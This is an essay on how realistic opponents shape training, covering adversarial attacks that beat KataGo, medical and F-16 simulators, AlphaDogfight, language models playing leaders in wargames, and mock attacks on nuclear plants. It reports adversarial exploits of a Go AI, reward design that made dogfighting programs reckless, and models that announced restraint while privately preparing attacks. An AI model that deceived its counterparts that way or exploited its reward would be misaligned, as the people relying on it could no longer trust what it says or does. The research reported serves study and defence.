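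Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. In their threat model, the attacker can run KataGo's neural network on any position but can't see its internal weights, and KataGo doesn't change while the attacker practises. During a game, the attacker can only place stones or pass.

Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games, but only against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games.

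The researchers repeated the training against the patched version, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. An unpatched KataGo that examines 4,096 positions before each move is strong enough to beat the best humans, but the attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against it. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

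This attacker was a bad Go player that lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo because nothing in KataGo's self-play, against a very strong opponent, had prepared it for the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. *Human games*, a collection of game records from the project, shows Pelrine beating a top KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games without computer help.

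### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which an attacker was already building a ring. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against one of the new versions. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different ring.

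Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). All three failed against newly trained attackers, even when the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move.

- **Practice from ring positions.** KataGo's developer kept adding examples as people found new versions of the attack. A retrained attacker still won 56% of games against the version from May 2024. Another attacker found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, although that trick worked less well when KataGo looked further ahead.
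- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker beat it 42% of the time.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a design that handles the whole board differently from KataGo's network. It lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it.

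These defences made some new attacks harder, though not impossible. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The original KataGo had lost almost every game at that higher setting. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computing than creating it. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, and the attacks used for practice had little variety, since nearly all of them were versions of the ring.

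The cause is still uncertain. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* attributes the misreading of circular patterns to the usual network design, and proposes combining it with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the same weakness, so the usual design can't be the whole explanation. They suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself may settle on a way of judging positions that no opponent ever challenges. KataGo has since added transformers to its training run, the first in August 2026. Judging by Tseng and colleagues' experiment, that change alone is unlikely to remove the problem.

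KataGo's practice mix contained almost no opponents like the attackers, so d, as defined earlier, was close to 1 and the formula gave no useful limit. The attackers had also trained against KataGo itself, so they were reacting to its strategy. Developers who train a language model to resist a fixed list of attacks face much the same problem.

### What carries over to people

The formula applies to any person or program that chooses whatever worked best in practice. The Go result also suggests a risk for an army that trains mainly against its own troops. Two American companies can make each other faster and more cunning without either one trying something that would never occur to an American officer, and better opponents of the same kind would not fix that.

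The size of the effects probably doesn't carry over from poker programs to soldiers. A poker program can fit its strategy to 5 million recorded hands, while a brigade gets only a few battles, so soldiers are unlikely to adapt as closely to an opponent's small habits. They can still learn obvious ones, such as a smuggler's habit of always coming at two in the morning. Soldiers also know that they are in an exercise and can discount what seems artificial, which a program trained only on the games can't do. Experiments on human trainees would be needed to measure how much this protects them.

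People can also learn a general idea from very few examples. Tseng and colleagues note that a novice can easily learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation. KataGo was trained on huge numbers of examples and still failed when the shape inside the ring changed.

A match in July 2026 showed how easily a person's preparation can fail and how fast a person can adjust. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that the program's second move in the first game was one humans seldom play. Shin thought it might have been a one-point mistake, but said it made a month of preparation "useless", and he lost.

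Shin had planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. In the second game, two days later, he dropped that plan at a critical moment and cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two. That move secured his advantage, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, and he won by 4.5 points. In the third game KataGo changed its opening again, and this time Shin stayed calm and won by 11.5 points, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

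Shin was playing ordinary Go, without the ring trick, and he is not a typical trainee. Three games are also too few to tell learning from luck. He said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with the same head start.

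## Is a more realistic opponent always better for learning?

Most experiments on realism and human learning come from medicine, where trainees practise on a stand-in for a patient. In these experiments, one simulator can look much more realistic than another but teach hardly any better. But patients don't hide or change tactics, so the results are better evidence about an opponent's appearance than about its behaviour.

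### Looking right and working right

Physical fidelity is how closely a simulator looks, sounds and feels like the real thing. Functional fidelity, sometimes called psychological fidelity, is how far it makes trainees decide and act as they would in the real situation. A simulator can have one without the other. For example, doctors learning to guide a needle into a blood vessel with ultrasound can practise on a chicken breast. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* points out that the chicken breast looks nothing like a patient but has the physical properties the exercise needs.

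Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, wanted medical teachers to abandon the word "fidelity" because it draws attention to technology and looks. They proposed "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment" instead, and urged designers to concentrate on the second. In a military exercise, a false turret that makes an American tank look Soviet adds physical resemblance. Functional task alignment improves if the tank also attacks at the speed of a Soviet one, because the defenders then have to decide when to fire and when to leave, as they would in a war.

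### What costlier simulators add

*The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 studies that compared realistic medical simulators with simpler ones and measured clinical performance. The studies covered using a stethoscope, surgical techniques, and complex tasks such as resuscitation. Trainees who used either kind of simulator did better than those who used none. The realistic simulators, some of which cost nearly six figures, had an average advantage of only 1% to 2%, and nearly all the studies found no significant difference between the two kinds.

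The stethoscope studies typically compared Harvey, a manikin with simulated heart sounds, with a CD of recordings. In a trial by De Giovanni, Roberts and Norman, students who had trained on Harvey scored 3.11 for identifying heart sounds, against 2.47 for the CD group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Harvey may therefore have taught students to identify heart sounds a little better, but the two groups were almost equal at diagnosis (2.94 and 2.84) and at examining patients. Norman (2014), in *Context, curriculum and competence*, recalls a colleague objecting that simulators much more realistic than Harvey now existed. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why such a large increase in realism, from a CD to a manikin, helped so little.

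A later analysis, *Efficacy of high-fidelity simulation in advanced life support training* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), is more favourable to realism. It combined 25 randomised trials, 18 of which compared realistic manikins with simpler simulation. At the end of the course, trainees who had used the realistic manikins scored 0.36 standard deviations higher in skill and 0.22 higher in knowledge. The skill gain would lift an average trainee above about 64% of the comparison group. The realistic manikins gave no significant advantage in skill after a year, and they did not improve teamwork or confidence.

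Surgical training shows a similar pattern. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education* reports that virtual reality simulators beat conventional teaching by 0.89 standard deviations and simple box trainers beat it by 0.71, but the difference between the two was not significant. Most of the benefit seems to come from practising at all, though realistic equipment sometimes adds a modest amount.

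### The F-16 simulators

A much-quoted US Air Force result on air combat comes from *Distributed Mission Operations Within-Simulator Training Effectiveness Baseline Study* (Schreiber and Bennett, 2006). The study covered 384 pilots, roughly a fifth of the Air Force's F-16 pilots, who spent five days in linked simulators in Mesa, Arizona. On Monday, each team of four defended a base against six fighters and two strike aircraft. The strike aircraft flew too low for the team's radar controller to see, so the pilots had to find them. The team then flew about 35 practice fights, and on Friday faced mirror images of Monday's scenarios without being told.

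On Friday, 58% fewer enemy strike aircraft reached their target and the teams lost 55% fewer F-16s. They shot down only 9% more enemy aircraft, so the pilots had mainly become better at stopping the strike aircraft and avoiding being shot down.

There was no comparison group, the squadrons had volunteered, and both tests took place in the simulator where the pilots had trained. Expert observers also gave higher marks on Friday, but the rise was larger among those who knew which day it was. Their average mark for flying rose from 1.20 to 2.40, compared with 1.85 to 2.33 among observers who watched recordings without knowing the day. The two groups didn't mark exactly the same teams and skills, but the difference suggests that some observers saw the improvement they expected. The computer counted the strike aircraft, so observers' expectations didn't affect that count.

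The study tested a week of training and can't show whether the opponent's realism mattered. Every team fought computer-generated aircraft that combined scripted flight paths with reactions to the F-16s, and no team trained against a better or worse version. Schreiber and Bennett complained that engineers had kept making such simulators more realistic although nobody had properly measured how much pilots learned from them. They left it to later studies to test whether the training carried over to real flying. This gap is serious because *Educational efficacy of high-fidelity simulation in neonatal resuscitation training* describes a study in which medical trainees improved in the simulator but may not have carried the improvement over to real cases.

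### Experiments that change the opponent

Few experiments vary the opponent, and fewer then test the trainees against a different one. *Security under Uncertainty* (Moisan and Gonzalez, 2017) compared three computer attackers, but each person faced only one of them. The 927 participants each started with 200 points and played 100 rounds of a simple game as the defender, choosing whether to monitor a network while the attacker chose whether to attack. The random attacker attacked half the time. The minimax attacker attacked with a fixed probability that gave defenders the same average result whatever they did. The adaptive attacker predicted each of the defender's choices from earlier ones and picked the best response.

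| Attacker | Average final score | Expected score with the best play |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 156 | 250 |
| Adaptive | 132 | 396 |
| Minimax | 67 | 67 |

The adaptive attacker was predictable enough for a perfect player to beat it by a wide margin, but people did worse against it than against the random one. Uncertainty caused much of the difficulty. When defenders knew exactly what each outcome was worth, they scored about the same against both attackers (163 and 159), but their average against the adaptive attacker fell to 107 when they didn't know how often monitoring would stop an attack.

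Each participant faced only one attacker, so the experiment measured how hard each attacker was to play against, not how well practice against one prepared people for another. The best strategy against the random attacker is to monitor every time, and people who faced it did so in 82% of rounds. Under the game's rules, someone who kept monitoring every time after switching to the adaptive attacker would lose nearly all 200 points, because the attacker would stop attacking and each round of needless monitoring loses two points. Real people would probably notice and adjust, and an experiment that switched attackers could measure how quickly.

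Chess players in effect switched opponents when they practised against computers and then competed against people. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) compared players before and after chess computers reached Western Europe in 1977 and the Soviet Union after 1989. Their working paper covers more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million tournament games, and a later version covers over 20,000 players and 500,000 games.

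The chess computers helped players improve, with Western Europeans getting better from 1977 and Soviet players beginning to catch up after 1989. Players improved more with white than with black. Early machines were more useful opponents when the human played white, so this difference makes it more likely that the computers caused the improvement. Players who had few local tournaments, and so few human opponents to practise against, gained the most.

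However, players with access to computers became less successful at exploiting a human opponent's blunders. Computers don't make the careless mistakes that people make when their concentration slips, so these players had less practice at spotting them. This is milder than negative training, since the players had missed a skill rather than learned a harmful habit, and on balance they still improved. An army that trains only against an expert opposing force may have the same gap, because its units will get little practice at punishing mistakes if the regiment in the Mojave makes few.

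### Meeting a Soviet-style attack for the first time

An Army study contains a clearer case of harmful habits. For *Battlefield Realism* (1981, issued as an Army research note in 1983), Warnick and Smith asked soldiers and Marines, 77 who had defended and 47 who had played the enemy, what they had learned from two exercises in which the enemy used Soviet tactics. In the first, at Fort Irwin in 1978, an enemy force of 31 vehicles charged American platoons through smoke, tear gas and simulated shellfire while jamming their radios. The second, called ARMVAL, was a Marine Corps test of a light anti-tank vehicle, and repeated three missions many times without smoke or jamming.

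Warnick and Smith heard that the simulated shelling at Fort Irwin had stunned some soldiers into inactivity. A few tanks never fired. Some platoons panicked and left while the enemy was still more than three kilometres away, but in almost all cases they stayed too long and the attackers overran them.

Training was part of the reason. Tank crews had learned to fire at about 1,500 metres, which is close to the best range for their gun but dangerous against a mass attack. An attacker moving at 15 to 20 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about five minutes, so a crew facing a large force had to start withdrawing within that time. Their normal exercises had not taught them this because the opponents moved more slowly.

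Even so, 60% of the ARMVAL defenders said they had not found any part of their job that had to change. They had to do the same things, such as moving after firing and keeping off the skyline, but faster and with fewer mistakes. About nine in ten expected regular exercises against such an enemy to improve their skills, and 82% said the exercises would make them more interested in training.

These are opinions rather than measurements, and the opponent was not the only new element. ARMVAL also used lasers to score hits, and troops who thought they had hidden well were surprised to find they hadn't. They fought over the same ground each time, and Warnick and Smith suspected that some had learned which landmarks were in range instead of how to judge distance.

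Many participants also refused to believe that Soviet troops would charge across open ground or keep following a dead leader's last order. The researchers thought this disbelief would make soldiers less willing to learn. They cited German accounts from the Second World War to argue that the tactics were authentic, and advised trainers to point out anything that safety or cost had made unrealistic. Trainees may dismiss the lessons of an accurate opponent if it seems fake to them.

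### Starting with a simpler opponent

A novice who loses to a fast attack under smoke and jamming has trouble telling which mistake mattered. Gaessler and Piezunka describe this as a general difficulty in learning any contest, because the result comes only after many moves and replies. A defeat by a simpler opponent has fewer possible explanations, and shorter fights allow more attempts.

Realism can also hinder learning. Chen, Grierson and Norman, in *Evaluating the impact of high‐ and low‐fidelity instruction*, note that a more authentic simulator is more complex, which may reduce learning, and usually presents each condition in fewer variations. *Technology-enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals*, a review of 59 randomised studies, concludes that simpler methods can still work, especially for inexperienced trainees. In Zeng and colleagues' analysis, residents (qualified doctors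 in specialist training) were the only group whose skills improved significantly with realistic manikins. This fits the idea that realism helps more later in training, though chance can easily distort subgroup results.

A simple opponent should still be skilled. In the chess study, only players weaker than the available computers improved, so the earliest machines, which played like amateurs at best, could teach beginners but not masters.

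Trainers can then raise the difficulty in stages. Commanders at ARMVAL recommended adding elements of the Soviet attack one at a time, such as numbers, speed, jamming, smoke and artillery, and reviewing each fight afterwards. The F-16 course also got harder over its five days, with more enemy aircraft, different types, sharper reactions and longer periods to defend. Neither programme had a comparison group that faced the full attack from the start, so support for training in stages comes more from reasoning and experience than from experiments.

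Defeat is useful as long as trainees can apply what they learn from it. The ARMVAL units lost their first encounters and needed at least four or five attempts before they were composed enough to handle the assault. At Fort Irwin, each platoon went through once. Soldiers who froze there learned that they were unprepared, but they had no second attack in which to try a different response. Trainees also need time to discuss what happened. The F-16 teams spent an hour and a half reviewing each hour of flying.

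Fear of defeat can also limit realistic training. Warnick and Smith found that commanders resisted realistic opponents because they feared that a loss would damage their careers. They urged the new National Training Center to keep exercises separate from formal evaluation and to resist pressure to "water down" the opposing force. A watered-down enemy stays weak so that the unit looks good, whereas staged training starts with a weaker enemy and builds up to the full-strength one.

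### Which kinds of realism matter when

The evidence suggests a rough order for adding realism.

| Stage of training | What should be realistic | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Learning one skill | The signs and timing that the skill depends on, such as a target's size or speed | Numbers, freedom to adapt, any detail that doesn't affect the skill |
| Combining skills | The enemy's main methods, with speed and numbers rising in steps | Exact equipment, every kind of interference at once |
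| Experienced teams | Freedom to adapt, enough skill to win, varied ground and opponents, some of whom make mistakes | Uniforms and the look of vehicles |
| Rehearsal for a known enemy | That enemy's equipment, methods and scale, all together | Only what safety and secrecy rule out |

A realistic appearance matters early in training if the skill being taught is recognition. Pilots had to learn how small a MiG looks before they could fight one. Students can learn heart sounds from a CD because they only have to listen.

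The medical trials are the best evidence for the first row. The third row is based on the chess study and on the game theory of opponents who react. The main reason for the fourth row is practical, since a unit about to fight has little time left to discover that it can manage speed, smoke and jamming separately but not together.

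## Can software play a human enemy?

Experienced teams need opponents who adapt, but people skilled enough to play them are scarce, so armed forces use computer-generated forces, which are simulated units controlled by software. Most follow a script, but developers have trained others by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Researchers have also had large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, play national leaders in wargames. Some of this software beats experts, but nobody has shown that any of it fights the way a particular human enemy would.

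### Opponents that follow a script

Programmers script an opponent by asking experienced pilots what they would do in various situations and turning the answers into rules. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe several scripted opponents that their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built for a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The simplest, Zombie, flies straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. Another, Bud, stands in for a novice pilot. It classifies each moment of the fight as one of a few situations and carries out the response the programmers wrote for that situation. For example, if an enemy closes in from behind, a scripted opponent of this type may slow down sharply so that the enemy flies past.

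A scripted opponent does only what its programmers thought of, while a human novice might panic, bluff or try something new. Trainees who face the script often enough can learn it instead of learning to fight. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Norway's defence research establishment, reports that handmade opponents take a long time to write and are still predictable. Instructors therefore spend time watching and steering them, so a person still plays part of the enemy.

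Researchers have worked for years on computer-generated forces that adapt. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) lists a 2014 paper arguing that rapidly adapting models were already viable for training. It also lists work on grammatical evolution, in which a computer breeds sets of rules and keeps the most successful. Strand and colleagues' system connects standard machine-learning tools to existing military simulators, so a learned opponent can replace a hand-coded one.

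Their system can also use imitation learning, in which a program copies examples of behaviour. Friendly pilots are easier to copy this way than Russian or Chinese ones, because an air force has far more recordings of its own pilots than of the enemy's.

Predictability can also be an advantage, because it makes trainees' scores comparable and lets beginners repeat the same attack.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

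In reinforcement learning, developers supply a simulator, choose what the program can observe and control, and set a reward for good results. The program tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to higher rewards more likely. Developers don't have to write the tactics, but the tactics the program learns depend heavily on the reward and the simulator's rules.

DARPA's contest, which ended in August 2020, showed how well this could work. Eight teams built programs to fly simulated F-16s in one-on-one gunfights. Falco, from a small company called Heron Systems, won. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Heron trained it for about five weeks, through billions of dogfights against a league of 102 other programs. Falco then faced an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 flying hours. Falco won all five fights.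 Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Banger never fired a shot.

Falco usually flew straight at its opponent, firing, and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The simulator made this tactic more attractive than it would be in real combat, and Air Force training rules forbid it.

| | AlphaDogfight simulator | Air Force training flights | Real combat |
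|---|---|---|---|
| Passing within 500 feet | Allowed | Forbidden | Possible, but risks a collision or damage from debris |
| Gun shots from nearly head-on | Allowed | Forbidden beyond 135 degrees | Possible |
| Information about the other aircraft | Exact and complete | What pilots see and sensors detect | What pilots see and sensors detect |
| Physical strain of hard turns | None | Severe | Severe |

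The simulated gun also made it easier to score hits. It fired no bullets, and did damage whenever the target was inside a narrow cone extending 3,000 feet from the aircraft's nose. Banger's headset was meant to show the same information the program received, but a person can't use exact figures to correct an aircraft's aim ten times a second, as Falco did.

The runner-up's design shows how rewards can produce recklessness. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's program, which also beat a weapons-school graduate 5–0. An aircraft lost if it took too much gun damage or flew below 1,000 feet. The gun did damage four times as fast from 1,000 feet away as from 2,500, which favoured getting close. Two of the program's three specialised parts concentrated on shooting. Their rewards penalised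 being shot and flying too low, but not passing dangerously close to the other aircraft, which a human pilot who wants to survive has reason to avoid.

Falco's disregard for the training rules was more realistic than its disregard for collisions, because a foreign pilot would have no duty to follow American safety rules either. Banger said that obeying the rules had built habits Falco could exploit, including a reluctance to fly as close or take head-on shots. Falco may therefore have exposed a case of negative training, even though its perfect information and fearlessness made it a poor copy of any human enemy.

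Banger survived longer in the fifth fight by changing tactics and taking the battle down towards the minimum altitude. The organisers did not allow the programs to learn during the event, so Falco could react to each manoeuvre but could not revise its strategy between fights. The five fights, about ten minutes in all, were too few to tell whether Banger would have found a weakness in Falco. Even KataGo, the superhuman Go program, had a weakness that a weak player could exploit.

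### From the simulator to the air

AI pilots have since flown real aircraft. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* describes tests that began in 2023, in which a modified F-16 called the X-62A fought a human-piloted F-16 at close range. Copp's (2024) *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* reports that in May 2024 an AI-controlled F-16 carrying the Air Force secretary chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour.

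A Swedish trial in 2025 moved on to fights in which the pilots can't see each other. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that an AI called Centaur manoeuvred a Gripen E fighter against a crewed Gripen D and told its test pilot when to fire simulated missiles. Centaur was also trained with reinforcement learning, according to Osborne in *Helsing And Saab-Developed Artificial Intelligence Flies Gripen*.

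In April 2026 the X-62A flew without the perfect information that Falco had. It used an infrared sensor to track a T-38 jet and made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* reports that such tests had typically used simulated sensor data, whereas real data are noisy and incomplete. The result removes a major objection to AlphaDogfight, though it comes from the company that built the software. An intercept is also easier than beating a pilot who fights back, because it only requires getting into a position to attack.

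In these flights, developers were testing AI as a future pilot for their own side, while the human in the T-38 played the threat. The same technology could fly an aggressor aircraft, but the developers would have to make it imitate a foreign pilot's tactics, mistakes and caution, which the trials did not test.

### AI in military training

Armed forces are also starting to use AI in training. In October, Harper (2026) reported in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* that US Marines and other service members would soon play against an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups.

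Other projects use AI to prepare or run an exercise. At the US Army's staff college, students and instructors built an AI-enabled wargame in little more than a week. DVIDS's *More than a buzzword* reports that 32 students played nine turns in a day, compared with about two in a dice-based game. They entered their plans and received about a page and a half on the results, which they could question and correct. Yastrzab's *Intel experts field AI tools in new training exercise* (2026) reports that trainers used AI to produce nearly 1,700 roles in two weeks for an interrogation exercise in Texas in February 2026. Without AI, the same team could create around 40 over months.

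More turns and more characters give trainees more practice and make the exercise harder to memorise. But these figures measure how much the software produced. Nobody tested whether the students planned better afterwards or whether the 1,700 characters behaved differently from one another.

### Language models as national leaders

To use a language model in a wargame, researchers give it a written briefing, a role and usually a list of possible actions. It then generates a decision, often with reasons. Its choices depend on patterns learned from a vast amount of writing and on later training to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. It can handle diplomacy, threats and unusual plans that would be hard to script, but it doesn't draw on any real commander's experience or orders.

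*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed comparison with people. The researchers recruited 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels. In the second of the game's two moves, a new AI-enabled American weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers also had three OpenAI models play the same game, with each model simulating whole teams of six. They ran 80 games per model and set-up.

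| | Human experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, out of 21, with no significant difference in frequency from the experts | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Chance of an aggressive second move after an aggressive first | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

The models and the experts agreed on roughly half of the actions, and both responded to whether China was trying to escalate. But the oldest model matched the experts on the most actions, so a more capable model does not necessarily imitate experts better. The study had only 48 human teams, so it could have missed smaller differences.

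The models were more cautious than the experts on some choices and less cautious on others. In the first move, every model was more likely than the experts to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets, though not to let it fire by itself. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) oversimplifies the study by summarising it as finding the models significantly more aggressive than people.

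Small changes in the set-up affected the models' choices. Models chose more aggressive actions when the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players before deciding, rather than asking directly for a decision. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, while longer discussions tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. The first priority was to protect American lives, so firing didn't plainly disobey the briefing, but someone writing that briefing would be unlikely to expect it to have this effect.

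Lamparth and colleagues also described every simulated player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in the team's actions. The players rarely disagreed, even when told to argue, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". An exercise designer who asked one of these models to play a cautious general and then a reckless one might have seen similar behavior from both.

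### Do newer models make better enemies?

Payne had three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The models sometimes announced restraint while preparing to attack, and they reasoned at length about what the other side believed. This behavior is much closer to that of a cunning opponent than anything in the harmonious discussions of 2024.

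However, no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Real leaders do sometimes back down, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he removed Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. A staff that trains only against an enemy who never concedes gets no practice at recognising a concession or offering a way out. The game may have been partly responsible, since every match produced a winner. Payne had no human players in the same game, so we can't tell how much of this behaviour came from the models.

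Deadlines also changed who won. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three that had one. Six games is a small sample, but the reversal suggests that one scenario is not enough to judge a model's temperament.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier experiments with similar problems. In one, five models each controlled eight simulated countries, and every model escalated at first, whether the game began peacefully, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. In another, the small model Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when playing the United States. The country's name could therefore affect a model's behaviour, even though Lamparth and colleagues' personality descriptions did not. The choice of model also partly determines how the simulated enemy behaves,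 and whoever makes that choice may not realise it.

### Are human role-players any better?

People who play an enemy also tend to think like themselves. The opposing force in the Mojave, for example, has American habits. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that the US Air Force plans to use AI to play both the enemy and its own side. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, cautioned that "adversaries may think differently than we do." He suggested building "personas of commanders", which is close to what failed with the models of 2024. Newer models may do it better, but a convincing persona could still reflect American assumptions about how a Chinese general thinks.

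Lamparth and colleagues' experiment can't show whether people or models play an enemy better, because everyone in it played the American side. The experts also leaned towards a US perspective. A model that matched them on all 21 actions would have imitated an American adviser very well, but that wouldn't show it could play a Chinese one. A fair comparison would need people and models to play the same foreign leader, and some record of what that leader did. Such records are scarce for China, which has not recently fought a major regional war that Americans could observe.

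People still have two advantages. Different people make different mistakes, so several role-players can give trainees several enemies, while 80 runs of one model may all repeat the same bias. An exercise can also recruit people who know the enemy first hand, as NATO did with Ukrainian drone crews. A model can draw on published accounts of the Russian army but has no first-hand experience of fighting it.

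### What software opponents are good for

Scripted opponents are best suited to basic drills and standard tests, where predictability does little harm. Trained software suits experienced pilots who need a fast, skilled enemy in a simulator, as long as developers limit the information it receives and penalise reckless flying. AlphaDogfight showed that such a program can beat an expert, but did not measure whether pilots fight people better after practising against it. The closest evidence comes from chess, where computers made players stronger but worse at exploiting human blunders. Pilots should therefore keep practising against human opponents as well.

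Language models are useful for producing many scenarios and characters, and for giving staffs more turns to try out plans. Trainers can vary the model and the wording, and discard any lesson that depends on one version. The experiments do not support using a model alone to rehearse against a named enemy, or treating its response to a plan as a forecast of what that enemy would do.

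## What have mock attacks on power plants, banks and offices shown?

Organisations outside the armed forces also pay people to stage attacks on them, and someone must decide how strong the attackers should be. The regulator decides this for American nuclear plants. European banks face attackers modelled on a threat report about the individual bank. A hospital that tests its staff with fake emails may pick them from a vendor's catalogue. The strength of the attackers can affect the result more than the defence does, and the people who choose it may benefit from an easy test.

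### The attackers a nuclear plant must defeat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees commercial nuclear power in the United States, sets a "design basis threat", a legally binding threat model for the plants. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), this threat model specifies how many attackers a plant must be ready for, how they are trained and armed, and what tactics they use. The published rule mentions well-trained attackers who are willing to die, help from an insider, automatic weapons, explosives and vehicle bombs. The number of attackers is secret so that terrorists can't bring more people than a plant has prepared for.

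To set the design basis threat, the NRC's analysts start from intelligence about what terrorists have done and could do. The commissioners make the final decision, and they also consider what they can reasonably ask of a private company. Plants do not have to defeat an attack by a foreign state, for example, because that is the government's job. The design basis threat therefore both estimates the danger and divides responsibility between the company and the government. A plant that meets the standard may still be unable to stop a larger attack.

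The NRC revised the threat in April 2003 in response to the attacks of September 2001, adding more attackers and a larger vehicle bomb. GAO's 2006 review found the process generally logical, but NRC staff had changed some recommendations, including some about certain weapons, after the nuclear industry objected. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of intelligence. GAO replied that the process made it look as though the NRC had based them on what the industry thought it could defend against. If a regulator removes a weapon from the threat because stopping it would cost too much, more plants will pass the test without being any safer.

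A mock force tests a plant by attacking it and trying to reach equipment whose destruction could release radioactive material. Before September 2001, according to the NRC, the attackers often included guards from the same plant, guards from other plants and members of state police tactical teams. The tests were therefore inconsistent, since one plant might face a police team and another its own guards. In 2003 GAO recommended making the exercises compulsory, giving the attackers everything the design basis threat allowed, and training them in terrorist tactics. The NRC adopted these recommendations, and in November 2004 it began testing each plant every three years, using laser equipment to score hits.

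Some weaknesses remained in the tests. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian complained that plants still had 8 to 12 weeks' notice of a test, that guards could tell to within minutes when the attack would begin, and that some of the referees were volunteers from the plant with no security experience. Brian runs the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), which campaigns for tougher tests, but she took several of these points from GAO. In one exercise, GAO also saw a lapse in protecting information about the planned attack.

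Mock attacks on nuclear plants are hard to run without warning, because people with imitation weapons will be running around a working reactor and the plant needs a separate shift of armed guards in case of a real attack. But guards who know that an attack is minutes away don't have to spot it on an ordinary night after months of nothing happening, so the exercise is a better test of their fighting than of their watchfulness.

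### Guards and attackers from the same company

In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying body, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply and manage the mock attackers. POGO had expected the NRC to create its own team. According to POGO, Wackenhut also supplied guards to 30 of the country's 64 nuclear plant sites, so at those sites its employees would be attacking their own colleagues.

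An attacker in this position can distort the result without cheating. If two plans of attack look reasonable, the team can choose the less inventive one, and nobody outside it will know. Wackenhut might lose a contract if its own guards were defeated, but at other sites it could benefit from showing that a rival's guards were poor. The same mock force might therefore have gone too easy on the guards at one plant and tried unusually hard at the next.

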